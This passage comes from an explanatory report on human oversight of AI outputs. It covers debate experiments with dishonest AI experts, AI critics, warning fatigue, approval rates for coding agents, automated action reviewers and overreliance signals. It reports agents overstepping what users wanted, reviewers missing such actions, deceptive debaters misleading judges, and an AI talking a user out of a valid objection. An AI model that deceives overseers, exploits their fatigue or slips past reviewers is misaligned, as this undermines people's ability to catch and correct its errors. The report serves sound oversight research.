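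*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption with people in the role of the AI systems. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. Two debaters read a science-fiction story from the QuALITY dataset and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In the consultancies used for comparison, the judge questioned a single expert, who was assigned the wrong answer half the time.

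Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies (p = 0.04), and debates were about a third shorter. The judges' mistakes help explain the difference. In 52% of the mistakes after consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest expert. In a debate, the opponent could quote that evidence even if the judge didn't know it existed.

The experiment also shows how costly overconfidence can be. Michael and colleagues scored judges by the probability they gave to the right answer:

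score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who answers 50% at the start scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after debates and −1.24 after consultancies. The penalty for extra rounds explains at most 0.2 of the −1.24, so judges in consultancies would have scored better by always answering 50%, even though they picked the right answer 74% of the time. They were too confident in the answers they got wrong. Judges in debates were better calibrated, but they were also overconfident when they felt at least 90% sure.

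When GPT-4 was the expert, judges were no more accurate with debate (78%) than with consultancy (80%). GPT-4 offered few quotations, often repeated them and rarely answered its opponent's points. It also argued unconvincingly for wrong answers, and judges were more accurate when it defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one.

AI debaters soon improved. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to generate 16 versions of each argument and kept the one a model rated most persuasive. Human judges who could not see the story the questions were about were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% with only the question and the two answers. In debates without judge participation, discarding judgments below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right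 on 94% of those.

In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive experts made judges less accurate in consultancies and more accurate in debates. Persuasive skill helps a lone expert hide a weak case, but in a debate it also helps an honest opponent expose one. This is encouraging for overseeing persuasive models, though the researchers warn that it depends on genuine quotations from the story. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different version, and a judge who cannot read the story could not detect it.

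### A baseline that is wrong half the time

These comparisons make debate look better than a comparison with a typical AI system would, because the lone expert defends a wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case for RLHF, in which a model has learned to mislead its raters, and they acknowledge that a real model may be right more often. Their results can be used to estimate what would happen if the expert chose which answer to defend.

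Dishonest human experts deceived judges 40% of the time. Judges were right 74% of the time overall, so they must have accepted the right answer from honest experts about 88% of the time. In a debate, judges pick the right side 84% of the time whichever answer an AI system originally proposed, so they would approve 84% of the system's right answers and 16% of its wrong ones.

| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | d′ | Accuracy if 50% of answers are right | Accuracy if 92.5% are right |
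|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 88% | 40% | 1.43 | 74% | 86% |
| Debate | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 84% | 84% |

The researchers estimate that someone who has read the story can match the official answer 92.5% of the time. If experts tried to be right, a judge would therefore be slightly more accurate with one expert than with a debate. Open consultancy has this advantage if judges treat experts who choose their own answer the same as other experts.

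But the table also shows that debate improved discrimination considerably, which overall accuracy can hide. With 400 answers, 370 of them right, debate would prevent about seven false approvals and add about 15 rejections of right answers. Debate is the better method if a false approval is more than about twice as bad as a wrongful rejection. If the concern is a model that deliberately defends wrong answers, the most important result is that the share of wrong answers approved fell from 40% to 16%, which doesn't depend on how often the model does so.

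### Debates with nothing to quote

For most questions, no single text gives a judge the answer. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims, the accuracy of judges who began with mainstream beliefs rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after debates but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancies. Consultancy also tended to make judges more confident, whether or not they were right.

Carro and colleagues chose scientific and technological topics that few people know about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. They recruited roughly equal numbers of people who started with true and with false general beliefs about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates, but the percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and at that size 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing between two answers. In the consultancy group, accuracy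 went from 51.3% to 48.8%, and the nine-point gap between the groups at the end could be due to chance.

Two of the study's other findings may be more useful. Across several of its debate conditions, people who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all participants. They were overconfident, but their confidence helped identify the more reliable judgments. Taking a majority vote among people who had watched the debates raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, while discussion after a debate added nothing. Majority votes also raised accuracy by several points in the fact-checking experiment. For an organisation with several raters, a majority vote on independent verdicts may be a cheaper way to improve accuracy than a more elaborate assistant.

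Part of the benefit of debate may come just from hearing both sides. Recchia and colleagues note that the strongest baseline in one 2024 study of debate resembled their own method, which presents one-turn arguments for each answer without rebuttals. Experimenters would have to compare debate with this method, using the same quotations in both, to learn what the rebuttals add.

### A reason to check or a verdict to trust

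All these forms of help give raters some material they can check and some indication of what to conclude, but in different amounts.

| Form of help | What the rater can check | What verdict it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected quotations | Whether the source supports the output | None directly | The AI may leave out the passage that matters |
| Reasoning, verdict and confidence score | Each step, with some effort | Accept or reject | The rater may adopt the verdict without checking the steps |
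| Critique | A particular fault in a particular place | The output is flawed | The fault may be trivial or invented |
| Debate | Quotations and replies to each argument | Two opposite verdicts | Without a source, the better speaker may win |

The experiments support giving raters help they can check, especially help that comes without a verdict. But a model cannot always explain why it rates an answer as flawed. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could tell flawed answers from sound ones with how well the models could point out the flaws, and concluded that even large models probably detect problems they do not put into words. A score for how likely an output is to be flawed can still help people decide which outputs to review first. McAleese and colleagues scored their critic's comments and found that people were more likely to find a real problem if they started with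 the answers whose critiques scored highest.

A critic can also mislead a rater when it reports no faults. If it usually reports some, the rater may take a report of none as approval. That inference is safest when the critic's mistakes are unrelated to those of the model it reviews.

How seriously a rater should take a critic's complaint depends on how often outputs are wrong. Suppose a critic reports a serious fault in 80% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones. If a quarter of 400 outputs are wrong, it flags 80 wrong outputs and 60 right ones, so more than half of its complaints are justified. If only 2% are wrong, it flags about six wrong outputs and 78 right ones, so a rater who believed every complaint would reject about twelve good outputs for each bad one. The critic is equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones in both cases, but in the second its complaints are useful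 only if the rater can check them quickly.

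## Keeping prompts effective over many approvals

An overseer whose AI critic raises 13 unfounded complaints for every justified one will probably stop reading the complaints. Most experiments on overseers lasted minutes or hours, so few could have detected this. A working overseer may see the same prompt thousands of times, and a prompt that helps with the first ten outputs may have no effect by the thousandth.

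### How warnings lose attention

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured it over three weeks with 102 students. Each weekday, the students installed and ranked three apps from an app store the researchers had built. Before each download, a screen listed the app's permissions. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had passed a quiz on these rules. They saw about five screens a day, more than a third of which listed a forbidden permission.

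At the start, students refused 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end, those who always saw the same design refused 55%, while those whose screen kept changing its colours, symbols or animation refused 76%. Students may have stopped obeying partly because nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning, or because the assignment had become tedious. Those reasons applied to both groups, so the 21-point gap probably reflects attention. A day without warnings restored some caution, but not enough to stop the decline. These rates cover only the forbidden apps, so they don't show whether the changing design also made students refuse harmless ones.

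Hospitals and clinics call a similar problem alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts, often with good reason. The 2017 study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The typical clinician accepted 19% of them. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

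If the extra reminders caused the drop, adding more can eventually reduce the total number that clinicians accept. With n reminders per visit, that total is proportional to n × 0.7ⁿ, which is highest at about three. Going from three to four would lower it by about 7%. The median clinician in the study already received 3.2. But the study was observational, and clinicians who received more reminders may have received less useful ones.

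Ancker and colleagues also tracked six new reminders from the time they were introduced and found no steady decline in acceptance. This suggests that clinicians were responding more to the number of useless reminders than to the repetition of a particular message. Removing useless warnings would address that problem, while changing a warning's appearance would do little.

### What approval rates reveal about AI agents

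Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%.

Such a high approval rate could result from carelessness, or from good review if nearly all the requests are harmless. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send its requests to a second AI agent instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approves about 99% of real requests, more than Claude Code's users do, yet it rejected 90.3% of the harmful actions in a synthetic test of overeager behaviour. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they don't approve everything,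 although a plan offers more to disagree with than a single command.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence of carelessness. While the testers worked on coding tasks, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

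| | Commands, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Blocked by both the tester and the automated check | 137 |
| Blocked only by the automated check | 800 |
| Blocked only by the tester | 6 |
| Approved by both | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check stopped alone. The testers were less likely to catch the commands that the check missed (5%) than those it blocked (15%).

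Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have stopped reading closely, or they may only have become more willing to approve. Suppose a tester starts out rejecting 17% of dangerous commands and 3% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well they tell the two apart) of about 0.9. If they become more willing to approve until they reject only 5% of dangerous commands, and d′ stays the same, they will reject about 0.5% of harmless ones. Anthropic doesn't report rejection rates for harmless commands at different points in the session, so its figures fit both explanations.

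The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers on a real project. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated check. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop during a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

Users can also turn off the requests altogether. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned on a mode that skips permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions when they were new and in over 40% once they had experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They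 may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. The figures don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

### When code review doubles

In code review, a second programmer approves a proposed change before it enters the product. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The average number of proposed changes per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The total volume of changes tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only 50%.

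| Share of proposed changes | Initial level | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Among the changes that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have given as much detailed attention as before but spread it over more code. These figures alone don't prove that review got worse, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

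The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is much weaker evidence that reviewers were catching errors. A company reverses a change only after someone notices a problem, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. The AI tools that took over much of the reviewing may have caught what people missed, or the code may have needed less correction. To separate these explanations, the company would need to know how many faulty changes its reviewers had approved.

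The thinner review was not specific to AI-written code. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern across 224 organisations, where human comments per thousand lines of code have roughly halved since early 2024. This rate fell for changes with and without traceable AI use. Part of the drop may be due to longer changes, since reviewers don't necessarily write twice as many comments on twice as much code.

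### The arithmetic of prompting less often

If overseers have limited attention, prompts should appear where they are most likely to prevent harm. Suppose an overseer approves 200 outputs a day, and answering a prompt such as "what is the most likely mistake, and where?" takes 30 seconds. Prompting on every output would take 100 minutes a day, while prompting on only the riskiest tenth would take 10.

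The benefit depends on how well the organisation can rank outputs by risk. The method by Farquhar and colleagues has an average area under the ROC curve of 0.79. If 2% of outputs are wrong, and the risk scores of correct and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width, a score with that accuracy would place about 43% of the errors in the riskiest tenth of outputs. Jain and colleagues found a similar concentration in their fact-checking experiment, where the 15% of sentences on which the AI was least certain contained 47% of its mistakes.

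Over a month of 20 working days, the overseer would see 80 errors. We assume that a prompt leads the overseer to catch 40% of the errors it appears on. In the last column of the table, we assume instead that this rate falls from 40% to about 12% after the first 50 prompts of each day, the same proportional drop as in Anthropic's experiment.

| Outputs with a prompt | Time per month | Errors caught if attention holds | Errors caught if attention falls |
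|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 33 hours | 32 | 15 |
| The riskiest 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 14 | 14 |
| A random 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 3 | 3 |

Prompting on every approval catches more than twice as many errors as prompting on only the riskiest tenth if attention holds, but almost the same number if attention falls. Prompting on only the riskiest tenth takes a tenth of the time. The table illustrates this trade-off but does not predict the result for any real prompt, because the 40% detection rate is invented and the decline in attention is based on simple permission requests.

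Selective prompting is also the wrong choice when errors cause very large losses. By the rule for worthwhile checks (e × s × L > t), a prompt on the riskiest tenth of outputs saves time overall if a false approval wastes more than about 15 minutes of work. For the other 180 outputs, the threshold is about 100 minutes. Someone who approves bank transfers may need a prompt on every one, or a different safeguard. Overseers who get used to prompts on risky outputs may also take the absence of a prompt as a sign that an output is safe, which would make them less likely to catch the 57% of errors that occur in outputs without prompts.

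### Uncertainty, stakes or the user's behaviour

A prompt triggered by the AI's uncertainty misses its confident errors. A trigger based on stakes avoids this problem because it does not have to predict whether an output is wrong. For example, Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit files and run programs without affecting anything outside, and it needs permission only to go beyond that area. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but a reviewing agent approved 713 and rejected seven. After four of those rejections, Codex found a safer method, so it had to stop and ask the user only three times.

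Three requests in 10,000 actions are few enough that a user might read each one properly, though OpenAI has not reported whether users do. The user never sees the dangerous actions that the automated reviewer approves. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. This is sensible, but Anthropic's own experiment suggests that they would need a better method than a long series of identical requests.

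In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to overwrite its history. Since the user knows what they meant and the reviewer does not, the software could ask the user in exactly these cases: "This will permanently overwrite the earlier versions. Did you want that?"

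Software could also look for signs of overreliance in how people work. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who did three tasks with a version of GPT-4 that gave plausible false information. The tasks were ranking survival equipment, summarising a scientific article and planning a trip to Copenhagen. Software grouped similar stretches of activity, and the researchers looked for groups linked to high or low overreliance. They describe five patterns:

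- People who overrelied copied and pasted more, about five or six times a minute during trip planning instead of one to three, and seldom edited the result.
- People who relied less often read the task carefully before turning to the AI.
- When ranking equipment, people who overrelied went back to the AI's answer for each item, while others read it once and then worked independently.
- People who overrelied moved whole blocks of text, while others edited individual words and sentences.
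- Some people who overrelied paused, questioned the AI about its answer and then accepted it anyway.

One participant who showed the last pattern had told the AI why they disagreed, "and it convinced me." The participant had noticed a possible error, as prompts are meant to help people do, but then raised it with the AI that had made it. A prompt should then direct the person to another source.

Liu and colleagues propose a response to each pattern. For instance, when someone pastes repeatedly, the software could highlight names and numbers that need checking. They have not tested these responses, and they say they have too little data to build a predictive model. The evidence for some patterns comes from very few people, such as nine for the pauses.

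Part of the link between copying and overreliance also comes from the study's design. In the summary and trip tasks, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors left in a person's final answer, so anyone who copied the AI's text was likely to score high. With an accurate AI, the same copying would be efficient. A trigger based on behaviour identifies people who are not checking, but it doesn't identify wrong outputs. It would work best combined with a measure of risk, so that a prompt appears when someone pastes a doubtful claim without reading it.

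### Weighing a prompt against annoyance

People can switch off an assistant that interrupts too often, and then they lose its useful warnings too. Relying on them to ask for help is also risky. *Walking the Line*, a 2025 conference talk, described an experiment in which people were poor at judging when to use a deliberately annoying AI helper. The researchers propose software that estimates how annoyed a person is and interrupts only when the expected benefit justifies the risk of being switched off.

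*When not to help* (2025) simulated a similar policy over 100 decisions. The simulated person decided correctly 85% of the time when advice always appeared, 77% when it never did, and 91% when the policy withheld it in familiar situations, which kept the person engaged. The simulation assumes that unneeded advice wears down engagement, so its results are not evidence that real overseers behave this way. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) also considers how likely a person is to accept advice that contradicts them, given how confident the person and the AI each are, so that an adviser can stay silent when speaking would do no good.

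For an approval prompt, these ideas add one term to the earlier rule:

show the prompt if e × s × L > t + a

The term a is the harm a prompt does by making the overseer pay less attention to later prompts, measured, like t, in minutes of work. Nobody seems to have measured a for people who approve AI outputs. An organisation could estimate it by randomly giving some overseers more prompts than others, then comparing how many planted errors each group catches on outputs where both see a prompt. It should also be careful with estimates of who will listen, because an overseer who ignores every warning has a low s and would get fewer prompts under the rule, although their approvals may need the most checking. Assigning a second reviewer would be better than withholding prompts.

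### What European law asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. It names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can remain aware of it. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

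The article does not prescribe a method for making people aware or set a limit on false approvals. The experiments give little reason to think awareness is enough. Skitka's students, the AI-trained physicians and the raters in Jain and colleagues' study had all been taught or warned about such errors, and wrong advice still misled many of them. None of them had to stay aware through months of routine approvals.

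A company might therefore try to meet the requirement with a training session and a permanent notice, the kind of message people stop noticing. To learn whether its overseers still catch errors at the end of a long day, the company would have to plant errors in both the morning and the afternoon and compare how often overseers approve them.
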